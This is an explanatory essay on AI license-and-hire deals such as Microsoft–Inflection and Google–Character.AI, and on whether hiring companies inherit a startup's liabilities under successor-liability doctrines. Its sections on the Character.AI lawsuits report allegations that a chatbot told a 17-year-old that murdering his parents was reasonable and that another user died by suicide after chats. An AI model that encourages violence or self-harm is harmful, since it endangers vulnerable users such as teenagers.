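# License-and-hire deals in AI and legal responsibility for the technology

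## What a license-and-hire deal is

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders and key staff without buying the startup. Lawyers and journalists also call this a reverse acquihire, a pracquisition (from "practically an acquisition") or a HALO deal (short for "hire and license out"). These deals spread through the AI industry from 2024, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have each used some version of them. The startup still exists afterwards, with its old debts, its old product and any employees who got no offer. If that product has harmed someone, or later does, it is not obvious whether the startup or the much richer company that now employs the people who built it is legally responsible.

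Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 became the model for license-and-hire deals. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, a leading researcher there, had started Inflection in 2022 to build a kind, supportive chatbot called Pi. Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* reports that Pi drew more than a million users and that investors put in over $1.5 billion, at a valuation above $4 billion. Then Suleyman announced that he was leaving to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Within hours it was clear that Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's seventy or so employees were going too. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its technology and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

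Inflection appointed new leaders, who turned from consumers to selling the technology to businesses. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, counts two employees who stayed. The company's chief operating officer nonetheless described it as "wholly independent" and said that Microsoft had no investment in it, a statement that Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, quotes. (Fridman lists Microsoft among the startup's earlier investors, so the second half of the statement is hard to square with the history, unless Microsoft had given up its stake by then.)

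### The parts of the deal

The hiring company makes job offers to individual founders and engineers and does not have to take the whole staff. Those who accept resign and sign employment contracts with the hiring company. Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection. Five months later, Google hired 30 of the 130 people at Character.AI, another chatbot startup.

Alongside the job offers, the hiring company signs a license, which is permission to use technology that someone else owns. Code and models that engineers produce at work normally belong to their employer, so without a license Microsoft's new staff could not safely have continued what they had been building at Inflection. In most of these deals the license is non-exclusive, meaning that the startup can still license the same technology to others. Hutchinson doubts that this freedom is worth much. She argues that it is helpful to mention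 to regulators, but that the technology loses much of its value without the engineers who made it. The hiring company may not value the license very highly either. Hutchinson cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting from 2024 in which people who worked on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with Character.AI's technology. According to Fridman, the hiring company's real aim is to get business information and know-how, which the new employees carry in their heads.

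The license fee goes to the startup itself, whose board decides what to do with it. Inflection, for example, used it to pay off its investors. The startup is not sold, and at most a minority of its shares change hands. It continues as a corporation under whoever is left to run it.

A license-and-hire deal differs from the older acquihire, in which a large company buys a whole startup mainly to get its team. Haekens quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing Facebook's policy in 2011: "We buy companies to get excellent people." Buyers could have simply made the engineers an offer, and Hutchinson draws on a 2013 study by the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to explain why they bought the company instead. Founders gained more prestige in Silicon Valley from selling a startup than from quitting one, and they wanted their investors to get a decent payout. Tax also helped, since money that an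 engineer receives for shares counts as a capital gain rather than as pay. In an acquihire, all the shareholders are paid for their shares, whether or not the buyer wants to hire them.

License-and-hire deals and acquisitions differ in how they expose a company to a startup's liabilities. A company that buys all of a startup's shares owns a business that still has its debts and lawsuits, and any judgment against the startup reduces the value of the purchase. A company that only signs a license and hires some of the staff does not own the startup, so it does not bear that loss as an owner.

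### Some legal ideas behind it

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners, directors and staff. It can own property, sign contracts, owe money and be sued in its own name. Inflection is therefore still the same legal person that built Pi, even though almost nobody from that time works there now.

A company's shareholders have limited liability. If the company cannot pay what it owes, its creditors can usually claim only the company's own assets, and the shareholders lose their investment but ordinarily nothing more.

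A tort claim is a lawsuit seeking compensation for wrongful harm, for instance harm caused by carelessness or by selling a dangerous product. It doesn't require a contract between the two parties. A pedestrian knocked over by a badly designed robot can sue its maker, and becomes a creditor of that company if the suit succeeds. Unlike a bank, the pedestrian had no chance to check beforehand whether the company could pay.

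Merger control is the review of mergers and acquisitions by competition authorities. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before sufficiently large acquisitions of shares or assets, and then to wait up to thirty days before closing. In the European Union, the test is whether control over a business changes on a lasting basis. Officials who review a merger consider its effects on competition, not who will compensate injured users. But merger control, like much of the law on inherited debts, starts with whether one company has acquired another, and the parties to a license-and-hire deal say that no acquisition has taken place.

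### The main deals

Amazon, Google and Meta made license-and-hire deals within eighteen months of Microsoft's, and Nvidia did so later. Their deals vary more than the shared label implies.

Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, is hard to classify. Fridman describes a payment of $14 billion for a 49% stake and an agreement that the chief executive and some top technical employees would join Meta, but she mentions no license. Meta thus bought almost half the company and moved only a handful of people, which is nearly the reverse of what Microsoft did. Hutchinson still counts the deal as a pracquisition, and a "friendlier" one from the investors' point of view. According to Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, Google (until then Scale AI's largest client) and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared their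 confidential information would reach Meta. A hiring company can therefore do a good deal of damage to a business it does not own, which matters to anyone with a claim against that business.

Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, went through a license-and-hire deal and then an ordinary acquisition. OpenAI had tried and failed to buy it at a valuation of $3 billion. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a license and hired the founders and the core technical team. That left about 250 people without leaders until Cognition, another AI startup, bought the company a few days later.

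Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has used the structure three times, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. The largest deal was with Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference, the running of AI models after training. Warren and Blumenthal, two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, put its price at $20 billion and say it appears to have been built to evade antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia described it to investors as "a non-exclusive licensing agreement". The $20 billion figure comes from the press, but Nvidia's accounts confirm that the sums are very large. On April 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) still owed $3.957 billion under the Groq license, which it listed as "accrued purchase consideration". In its accounts for the half-year to July 26, Nvidia (2026) recorded $2.944 billion of payments on a line named after Groq. Accountants normally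 use "purchase consideration" for the price of a business, so it is an odd label for a license fee, though it does not determine the deal's legal status. Groq is still operating. Dina reports that it raised $650 million for the continuing business and then, in August 2026, another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia taking part.

In the same month Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the software that Poolside, a coding-model startup, uses to build its AI. It also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees and invested $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which implies a stake of roughly 8%. The newsletter Newcomer first reported these terms, from a letter to Poolside's investors. Bloomberg got the main terms from its own sources, according to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*. Poolside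 told investors in the letter that the deal "is not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", a claim that has some merit because the three founders are staying. That leaves Poolside much better placed to look after its old models than Inflection was with two employees, although Poolside plans to hand the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

In the table, "reported" marks a price that comes from the press or a leaked letter and not from a company's own accounts.

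| Deal | Price | Staff who moved | License or stake | The remaining company | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million (reported) | Suleyman, Simonyan and nearly all of about 70 staff | License to its AI models | New leaders; sells technology to businesses | Fridman; Haekens |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $25 million for the license, or at least $330 million in all (both reported) | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | License to its AI models | Four people still there in August 2025 | Fridman; Haekens |
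| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion (reported) | Founders and 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive license | Employees own and run it; it no longer develops its own models | Fridman; Haekens |
| Amazon and Covariant (robotics), August 2024 | $380 million (reported) | Founders and about a quarter of staff | Non-exclusive license | A "zombie", according to a whistleblower in January 2025 | Fridman |
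| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14 billion (reported; nearly $15 billion in some accounts) | Chief executive and a few top researchers | 49% stake | Active; cut 200 jobs in July 2025 | Fridman; Haekens |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion (reported) | Founders and core technical team | Non-exclusive license | Cognition bought it within days | Fridman; Haekens |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica (networking chips), September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock (reported) | Chief executive and other key staff | Non-exclusive license | Continues as a separate company | Hutchinson; Dina |
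| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion (reported) | Chief executive, president and top engineers | Non-exclusive license | New leaders; valuation of $3.5 billion in August 2026 | Warren and Blumenthal; Dina |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares (reported) | Offers to 109 staff; the founders stay | Non-exclusive license and a small stake | Continues under its founders | Dina |

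The two reported prices for Amazon's deal with Adept probably cover different things. Haekens gives $25 million in license fees and adds in a note that, according to the *New York Times*, Amazon would pay at least $330 million in total. Fridman treats the sum as undisclosed. Hutchinson writes that Adept's investors recovered the $414 million they had put in. A payment of $25 million would have covered only a small part of that, so the larger figure looks like the better guide to the whole deal.

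Even Nvidia does not always choose a license-and-hire deal. On September 3, 2026, two weeks after the Poolside news, it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, outright for $12.9 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Much of Hugging Face's value presumably lies in the platform and its users, which Nvidia could not have got by hiring engineers and licensing code.

### Why companies choose this form

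The best-supported motive is avoiding merger control. People involved told the *New York Times* in 2024, in a report that Haekens cites, that a "desire to sidestep regulatory scrutiny" was driving the deals. Neither Microsoft nor Inflection notified the US authorities, although the sum was far above the notification threshold for an ordinary acquisition. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an inquiry into the deal. Fridman argues that the startups were all successful enough to be worth the cost of a formal purchase, so a buyer who passed that up probably had a reason.

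Poolside does not fit that argument so well. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Poolside's founders told shareholders they had needed $2 billion within six weeks in late 2025 to secure a large cluster of AI chips, but failed to raise it in time and lost the cluster. About 100 Poolside engineers are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open models, according to the same report. A startup that cannot pay for the computers it needs may take a license-and-hire deal because it is the best offer available, regardless of the other company's views on regulators.

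The companies' defenders would probably give speed as the first reason for these deals. Hutchinson points out that the parties have no merger agreement to negotiate and no waiting period between signing and closing, and Haekens notes that they reached these deals within weeks. An ordinary acquisition can fail before it closes. Penguin Random House agreed in 2020 to buy its rival publisher Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion, lost in court almost two years later and owed the seller a $200 million breakup fee. But license-and-hire deals are quick mostly because nobody reviews them first. The basic American waiting period is only thirty days, and the long delays come when the authorities decide to look closely. Significant merger investigations now average nearly a year, according to a study that Hutchinson cites.

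Hiring companies want these people because few researchers have worked on the most advanced AI systems, and have competed for them so hard that they have drawn many away from universities. Fridman cites figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. An acquihire would bring in the same people, but a license-and-hire deal lets the hiring company leave out the other employees. Hutchinson considers it the more efficient arrangement for this reason, and the investors and remaining employees are left worse off.

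Saving money explains these deals less well than it seems to. Founder Collective, a venture capital firm, asks in *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* why anyone would pay $10 billion for a company when $2 billion buys the technology and the best fifth of the staff. Fridman suggests a rough test. If the structure is merely a way around merger review, the license fee should about equal the price of a merger minus the expected cost of the review. The Windsurf deal comes close, since Google paid $2.4 billion and OpenAI had offered $3 billion. Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection, which was valued at $4 billion, looks like a bargain, but Character.AI got $2.7 billion on a valuation of only $1 billion. Valuations from funding rounds are not sale prices, so these comparisons are rough, but they do not show a consistent discount.

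There is no evidence that companies choose these deals to leave the startup's liabilities behind, the motive that would matter most for responsibility. Hutchinson, Fridman, Haekens and Siegel Singh do not mention it among their explanations, and the insiders quoted by the *New York Times* talked about regulators. Founder Collective's list of advantages includes "risk mitigation", but this means that the hiring company has no large write-down to announce if the technology disappoints. The $30 million that Microsoft paid for a promise not to sue does show that the parties had lawsuits in mind, but only lawsuits over the hiring, and the promise did not bind users of Pi.

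The silence is weak evidence either way. These sources are all about competition, investors or the market for engineers, and companies seldom explain their liability planning in public. Lawyers who prepare an acquisition routinely look for claims against the target, so it would be surprising if nobody at Google or Microsoft had noticed that in a license-and-hire deal such claims stay, by default, with the startup. Still, it is a guess that they noticed, and a further guess that it influenced their choice.

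## When one company inherits another's liabilities

A company that merges with a startup inherits its liabilities, but a company that buys only the startup's assets usually does not. The common claim that buyers inherit a startup's liabilities and licensees do not is therefore only partly true. A license-and-hire deal starts from the same rule as an asset purchase. The two differ mainly in how easily a claimant can use the exceptions, under which courts sometimes make the buyer or licensee pay anyway.

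### One claim under four structures

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the startup's chatbots. *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2024) alleges that one chatbot told a 17-year-old, J.F., that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. Suppose J.F. had won $10 million (an invented figure) from Character.AI for chats before its August 2024 deal with Google. Whether Google would have to pay depends on the kind of deal it made.

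If Character.AI had merged into Google, Google would owe J.F. the full $10 million. Character.AI is a Delaware corporation, and under section 259 of the Delaware Code (2025) "all debts, liabilities and duties" of the companies in a merger attach to the one that survives, as if it had incurred them. But a large company usually sets up a subsidiary and merges the startup with that instead, in which case the subsidiary would owe the money.

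If Google had bought all the shares, Character.AI would still be the company that owed the money. Skadden lawyers Furfaro and Salins (2013) write in *Successor Liability in Labor and Employment Cases* that the successor is generally liable after a stock sale or a merger, but after a stock sale the "successor" is the same company with a new owner. J.F. could collect from whatever Character.AI had, and Google would bear the loss only as its owner. Google would probably pay anyway, to protect a business it had just spent billions on.

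If Google had bought the models, the app, the name and the user accounts, but not the company, J.F.'s claim would normally have stayed with the seller. The seller would have had the purchase price, at least until its directors paid it out. The law firm Stradley Ronon (2026) calls the chance to limit inherited liabilities a key advantage of buying assets over buying shares or merging.

In the actual deal, Google took a license and hired some of the staff, and J.F.'s claim again stayed with Character.AI. The company still owns its technology and runs its app, so he can sue a functioning business, though the people who built the product have left.

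### The general rule and its exceptions

The law on asset purchases is mostly state law, and most states have nearly the same rule. The Supreme Court of California gave a standard version in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977). A company that buys another's principal assets does not take on its liabilities unless the buyer expressly or implicitly agreed to, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or the deal was a fraudulent attempt to escape the seller's debts. Pennsylvania has a fifth exception, for deals in which the buyer paid too little and nobody provided for the seller's creditors. Both unpaid suppliers and injured people can use the exceptions. In *DeJesus v. Park Corp.* (2013), for example, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a worker hurt by a seller's machine could rely on one.

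In Massachusetts, a company cannot be a successor unless it received "all, or substantially all" of the other company's assets (*Premier Capital, LLC v. KMZ, Inc*, Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2013). A non-exclusive license fits this test poorly because the startup still owns its technology. The tax firm Andersen (2025) describes the hiring company in these deals as taking a license "instead of" acquiring the startup's stock or business assets. Hiring the startup's employees doesn't transfer its assets either, because a company doesn't own its employees.

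A claimant could cite the hiring company's own accounts in response. The Texas families' lawyers cite a 2024 filing in which, they say, Google's parent Alphabet reported $410 million for "intangible assets" on top of the $2.7 billion in cash. But a license is an asset to the company that holds it even when the licensor has given up nothing, so the accounts do not prove that the startup gave anything up. A claimant would be more persuasive starting from Hutchinson's doubts about what the license is worth by itself, and arguing that the license and the hiring together took most of the startup's value. No published US ruling appears to have applied successor liability to an AI license-and-hire deal, but one federal judge has accepted a similar argument about a much smaller company.

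### A founder who changed employers

Anthony Vegnani won a judgment of more than $600,000 against Mass Medical Services (MMS), which arranged medical examinations for insurers, and against its owner, Michael Deleo. By then Deleo had gone to work for Medlogix, a larger firm in the same business, first as a contractor and then as vice president of sales. One colleague moved with him, and the two had made up half of MMS's staff. Medlogix signed no merger agreement and argued that it had simply hired a salesman.

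Judge Leo Sorokin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim before trial. In *Order on Medlogix, LLC's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2021), he held that a jury could find that Medlogix had acquired substantially all of MMS's assets, including Deleo's contacts with customers and doctors, the website, the office and the old examination records. Medlogix had also paid about $180,000 toward MMS's debts, and its agreement with Deleo required him to wind MMS down. Deleo had told his landlord that he had sold the company to Medlogix.

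Sorokin's order helps anyone suing a hiring company, because it treats relationships that move with a person as assets a company can acquire. He also insisted that judges look at the real nature of the deal rather than let the wording of the contracts decide the matter. But he decided only that a jury should hear the claim. There was also evidence that MMS had no cash and little of value besides Deleo's contacts and reputation, whereas Inflection kept its models and received $650 million. Successor claims over businesses built on people can also fail before trial. In *Alan Weinshel vs. Southcoast Physicians Group, Inc* (2023), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld a ruling without trial against a man who said that one physicians' group had succeeded to another's contract.

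### De facto merger

A de facto merger is a deal that has the effect of a merger without being formally structured as one. The usual four-factor test comes from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Cargill, Inc. v. Beaver Coal & Oil Co.* (1997), in which a heating-oil dealer sold its business before paying its wholesaler and the court made the buyer pay. Judges weigh the factors together, and none is decisive alone. The table applies them to the two best-known deals.

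| Factor | Microsoft and Inflection | Google and Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Management, staff and business continue at the hiring company | Largely met for people: Suleyman, Simonyan and nearly all of about 70 staff moved | Partly met: the founders and 30 of 130 staff moved, but the app did not |
| The startup's owners become owners of the hiring company, because it paid in its own shares | Apparently not met: the license fee paid off investors | Apparently not met: Google paid in cash |
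| The startup stops its ordinary business and dissolves | Not met, though it turned from consumers to businesses | Not met, though it no longer develops its own models |
| The hiring company takes on the debts needed to keep the business running | No sign of it | No sign of it, though the families allege that Google financed 18 months of operations |

A claimant can easily show continuity of staff and management, especially against Microsoft, but continuity of ownership is much harder to show. According to Stradley Ronon, the Pennsylvania Superior Court explained in *Campbell v. WeCare Organics* (2025) that ownership matters because the exception exists to stop a seller's owners from keeping the benefit of the assets after the sale has removed the debts. Denali Water Solutions had bought most of the business of WeCare, a waste company that owed money to the hauler Jonathan Campbell, and had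 given WeCare's founder a three-year employment contract. The trial judge treated the contract as continuing ownership, but the Superior Court disagreed because the contract gave the founder no shares in Denali.

That reasoning helps hiring companies less than it first appears to, because technology companies commonly pay senior engineers partly in shares. Stradley Ronon warns buyers that giving shares to the seller's founder raises the risk of a de facto merger, even under a separate employment contract. Hutchinson notes that Nvidia paid for Enfabrica's license and people in cash and stock, and that outsiders don't know how much was for the license and how much for the people. A claimant could argue that the stock was part of the price of the startup. The hiring company would reply that the stock was pay for future work, and would probably win if the license fee alone looked like a fair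 price.

The structure of these deals protects the hiring company most on the question of dissolution. In *Campbell*, WeCare had kept some contracts and equipment and had told its vendors that it had sold only part of its business. The Superior Court held that this might be enough to defeat the claim, although WeCare later collapsed. Stradley Ronon advises buyers to let the seller keep part of its business or to have it reinvest some of the sale money in its operations. The Inflection and Character.AI deals both fit that advice. The Texas families' lawyers alleged, however, that Google had left behind "a shell of a company" and that the 18 months of financing were really a wind-down period. Character.AI was still operating in January 2026, which makes the allegation harder to sustain.

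The result also depends on which state's law applies. TMCA's *Unwanted Baggage* describes a case in which the court applied Delaware law because the company was incorporated there. Delaware finds a de facto merger only when a buyer takes all the assets and all the liabilities and pays in its own stock, directly to the seller's shareholders. As far as is publicly known, neither Microsoft nor Google did any of the three. A lawyer suing Google would prefer to sue in Massachusetts, but Google could argue for Delaware's narrower test because Character.AI is incorporated there.

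### Assumption, mere continuation and fraud

A hiring company that promised to pay a startup's debts would be liable for them, but there is no sign that Google or Microsoft made such a promise. Courts can also infer one from conduct. Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm, explains that New York judges look for signs that the buyer intended to pay the seller's debts, and find them more readily when the sale has left the seller a "mere shell". With two remaining employees, Inflection might look like one, at least in the first weeks. But judges still need some evidence of intent, and paying for a license is different from agreeing to pay the startup's creditors.

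Mere continuation applies when a business changes its legal form but the same people stay in charge. In *Milliken v. Duro Textiles*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2008) required the same directors, officers and stockholders on both sides, and only one company left at the end. No license-and-hire deal comes close to meeting that test. California's version is looser on paper. Its courts have required one or both of two things: a price that was inadequate or out of reach of the seller's unsecured creditors, or at least one person who was an officer, director or stockholder of both companies. Suleyman, who led Inflection and then a Microsoft division, might satisfy the wording about shared officers, but a judge is unlikely to call Microsoft a continuation of a startup with seventy employees. Claimants have a better chance with the wording about price. The $2.7 billion Google paid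 was clearly adequate, but most of it may not have stayed where J.F. could reach it.

Fraud requires proof that the parties meant to escape the startup's debts. The available evidence on motive concerns avoiding merger review by competition authorities, which is not a fraud on injured users. Creditors who think the license fee went to the wrong people may do better under the law of voidable transfers, which does not always require proof of bad intent.

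The ordinary exceptions therefore probably fail against Google and Microsoft. Inflection is the closer case, because almost everyone left, and a Massachusetts judge might let a jury hear it. The lawyers for Character.AI's users seem to have reached a similar view. The Texas complaint's summary of claims includes strict liability, negligence, and aiding and abetting by Google, but no successor claim. MLex (2025), a legal news service, reported that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot, had added detail to her aiding-and-abetting claims against Google. The judge in her case had already let claims about Google's own part go forward. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle with families in several states, with no admission of liability in the filings. Those cases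 will therefore not produce a ruling on whether Google inherited Character.AI's liabilities.

### Product-line and continuity-of-enterprise rules

Some states go further to protect people hurt by defective products. California's rule comes from a case brought by Herbert Ray, who fell from a ladder in March 1969. The ladder's maker, the Alad Corporation, had sold its factory, stock, name and goodwill the previous summer for a little over $207,000 and then dissolved. The buyer formed a new Alad Corporation, which kept making the same ladders with the same workers and selling them to the same customers.

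The judges found that none of the four ordinary exceptions applied. The new company had not promised to pay for injuries from old ladders, the price was fair, the owners were different and there was no fraud. They held the new company liable anyway, under what lawyers now call the product-line rule, and gave three reasons. The sale and dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's chance of recovering from the original maker. The new company had the factory records and staff to estimate the risk from old ladders, and could spread the cost among its customers. It was also profiting from the old company's reputation, which the old company could not have done without being liable for defects in its ladders.

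Against Google, the argument about knowledge works fairly well, because the people who built Character.AI's models now work there. The other two arguments do not work, because Character.AI still exists and Google does not sell chatbots under Character.AI's name or to its customers. The California judges distinguished an earlier case, *Schwartz v. McGraw-Edison*, in which the maker survived the sale of its business and kept substantial assets, so the injured child still had a company to sue. Character.AI looks more like the company in *Schwartz* than like the old Alad, as long as it can pay.

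The product-line rule is also limited to strict product liability, a California appeals court held in *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999). Under strict liability, a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The rule would therefore not cover J.F.'s negligence and deceptive-practices claims. California courts also used it rarely at first. A lawyer at Reed Smith counted a 1998 ruling as only the second to hold a successor liable under the rule, 21 years after *Ray* (Stanley, 1998).

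Alaska has a broader rule. According to a document from the Alaska Legislature (2002), the state's supreme court accepted "continuity of enterprise" in *Savage Arms v. Western Auto Supply* (2001) as a ground for making a buyer pay for injuries from the seller's products, including injuries nobody knew about at the time of the sale. Under this test, a court asks whether the business has continued with much the same people and operations, and does not require the same shareholders. That removes the requirement that usually defeats claims in license-and-hire deals. Microsoft would be more exposed under this rule than under any other discussed so far, because nearly everyone at Inflection went to work on AI for it. It could still argue that it had not bought an enterprise and that Inflection was continuing its own business.

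### The federal labor-law test

Federal courts use a separate test for employees' claims, and it gives the workforce far more weight. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), a bottling company had illegally fired a worker and then sold its business to a buyer who knew about the case. The US Supreme Court upheld an order that made the buyer responsible too. Furfaro and Salins summarize the Court's reasons as avoiding labor strife, protecting the victims, and ensuring that other workers were not afraid to use their rights.

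Later courts extended the test to discrimination, pensions and unpaid overtime. They ask whether there is "substantial continuity" between the two businesses. A widely used list from 1974 has nine factors. Most are about daily work, such as whether the new employer has the same staff, supervisors, jobs, premises, equipment and product. The others are whether the new employer knew of the claim and whether the old one can pay. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court found continuity even though the new textile company started seven months after the old one collapsed and recruited through newspaper advertisements.

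The Seventh Circuit's *Brian Teed et al. v. Thomas & Betts Power Solutions, L.L.C.* (2013) most clearly explains why such a test exists. Workers at JT Packard, a company that serviced backup power equipment, had sued for unpaid overtime. Packard had guaranteed a $60 million loan to its parent company, and when the parent defaulted, a receiver auctioned Packard's assets. Thomas & Betts bought them for about $22 million, on the express condition that it would not be liable in the overtime suit, and offered jobs to most of the staff. Wisconsin's ordinary rule would have let that condition shield Thomas & Betts from liability, but the federal judges made it pay about $500,000.

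Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that workers usually cannot stop their employer from selling the business to escape their claims. Without successor liability, a company could break the law, sell its assets and dissolve. He was not very concerned about the cost to buyers, because a buyer who expects to inherit a claim will offer less for the business. He proposed making successor liability the default in federal employment cases unless there is a good reason against it. For example, the buyer might have had no notice of the claim, or workers with unsecured claims might be paid ahead of a bank with a security interest in the same assets.

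Even this test assumes a purchase. The D.C. Circuit (2001), quoting earlier rulings, said substantial continuity exists when a new company has "acquired substantial assets of its predecessor" and carried on its operations. Furfaro and Salins describe a claim that failed. The discount chain Dollar Tree took over only the lease of a bankrupt competitor's store, trained people in its own methods and hired just two of the old employees, and the Ninth Circuit held that it was not a successor. An Inflection employee with an overtime claim against Microsoft would have a better case than the one against Dollar Tree, but would still have to persuade a judge that a license counts as substantial assets.

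A company that hires another's workers without buying anything from it can take on some duties to those workers, but these are quite different from a duty to pay the former employer's debts. Judge Pierre Leval discusses an example in his concurrence in *State of New York v. National Services Industries, Inc.* (2003). Burns, a security firm, won a contract that a competitor had held and hired enough of the competitor's guards to make up a majority of the workforce on that job. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to honor the union's contract with the old employer.

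### Could the labor test cover people hurt by a product?

Judges could reasonably adopt a similar rule. Posner's reasoning applies at least as well to J.F. as to Packard's workers. Employees know who they work for and can sometimes organize or leave, whereas a teenager using a chatbot has no say in whether its founders move to Google and will probably not hear about it until afterwards. The price argument also applies, since a hiring company that expected to share in old claims could pay less for the license or insist that the startup keep enough money to meet them. The California judges in *Ray* already drew on labor cases, including *Golden State Bottling*, to show that courts may depart from the ordinary rule when it would defeat the purpose of a statute or doctrine.

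Applying the labor test, substantial continuity, to product injuries raises a legal difficulty and a practical one. Federal judges created the test to serve federal employment statutes, but most product injuries come under state law. Federal judges have also become reluctant to use it elsewhere. In *New York v. National Service Industries* (2003), a trial judge had used the test to hold that a company that bought a laundry business's assets should pay to clean up a landfill. The Second Circuit rejected the test for pollution claims. A state court could still adopt a similar rule, as Alaska's did, but a claimant could not simply cite *Teed*.

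The practical difficulty is more serious. If hiring a team meant taking on its old employer's debts, companies would hesitate to hire engineers from any startup in legal trouble, and much of the harm would fall on the engineers. Employers could also avoid the rule by making fewer offers. Thomas & Betts knew about a single modest lawsuit before it bid, whereas Google would have taken on an unknown number of claims, most not yet made, from millions of users. Posner's point about price applies poorly when neither side can estimate the liability.

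These objections support a narrow rule much more strongly than they support having no rule. A court could limit the rule to cases where the hiring company took a license and most of the staff, carried on similar work, and left behind a company that cannot pay. The rule would then not apply to ordinary recruitment or to a deal like Poolside's, in which the founders stay and the startup keeps operating. It probably would not apply to Google either, since most of Character.AI's staff stayed and the app is still running. Microsoft's deal with Inflection would meet the staff and license conditions. Whether a user of Pi could recover from Microsoft would depend mostly on how much of the $650 million Inflection still had.

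## When a company is liable for its own part in a product

A hiring company can owe compensation for its own conduct even if it inherits no liability. Megan Garcia sued Google on this basis after her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. She argued that Google had supplied part of the chatbot he was using and had knowingly helped Character.AI release it. Any hiring company that sells a product built with the licensed technology can also be liable as that product's maker.

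### Making its own product

If Microsoft built a chatbot on Inflection's models and the chatbot harmed someone, the injured person could sue Microsoft as the chatbot's maker. Under strict liability, they would not have to find out whether the defect came from Inflection's code or Microsoft's. Microsoft might recover some of the damages from Inflection, depending on the license. A license-and-hire deal therefore does not protect the hiring company from claims over its own products.

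A claimant has to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, because strict liability does not cover services. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered this in her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and the defendants called Character.AI's app a service. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's complaints were about its design, such as that it did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She cited a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver allegedly distracted by the app.

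In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between the app's defects and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is convincing for the mannerisms, which are largely words like "Uhm", but less so for a missing age check.

None of this helps someone hurt by the startup's old product, since Setzer was talking to Character.AI, not a Google product. But hiring the founders could make future claims against Google easier. One of them, Noam Shazeer, now co-leads work on Gemini, Google's main AI model (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). If Gemini harmed a teenager in a similar way, a claimant could cite what Shazeer had learned at Character.AI as evidence that Google knew of the risk.

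### Supplying a component

Garcia traced Google's involvement to well before the license. Shazeer and Character.AI's other founder, Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked Google to release it, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They began work on the startup while still at Google, left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 the startup began using Google's cloud service, and Google received a convertible note, a loan the lender can turn into shares.

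Under Florida law, the manufacturer of a component part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google part in Character.AI or shown that Google had participated in integrating one.

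Conway agreed that it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to LaMDA, because Google had made that technology public. She compared this to an earlier case, in which a generic drug maker's copying of a brand-name drug's label did not make the brand-name company a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, and had contributed intellectual property to it. She made the first of these allegations "on information and belief", meaning she believed it without direct knowledge.

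Conway relied on the cloud service when considering Google's participation. Garcia alleged that Character.AI would not have been a product without Google's specialized chips. Conway contrasted this with a case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The judge in that case found no substantial participation because most parts are designed to work in a particular finished product.

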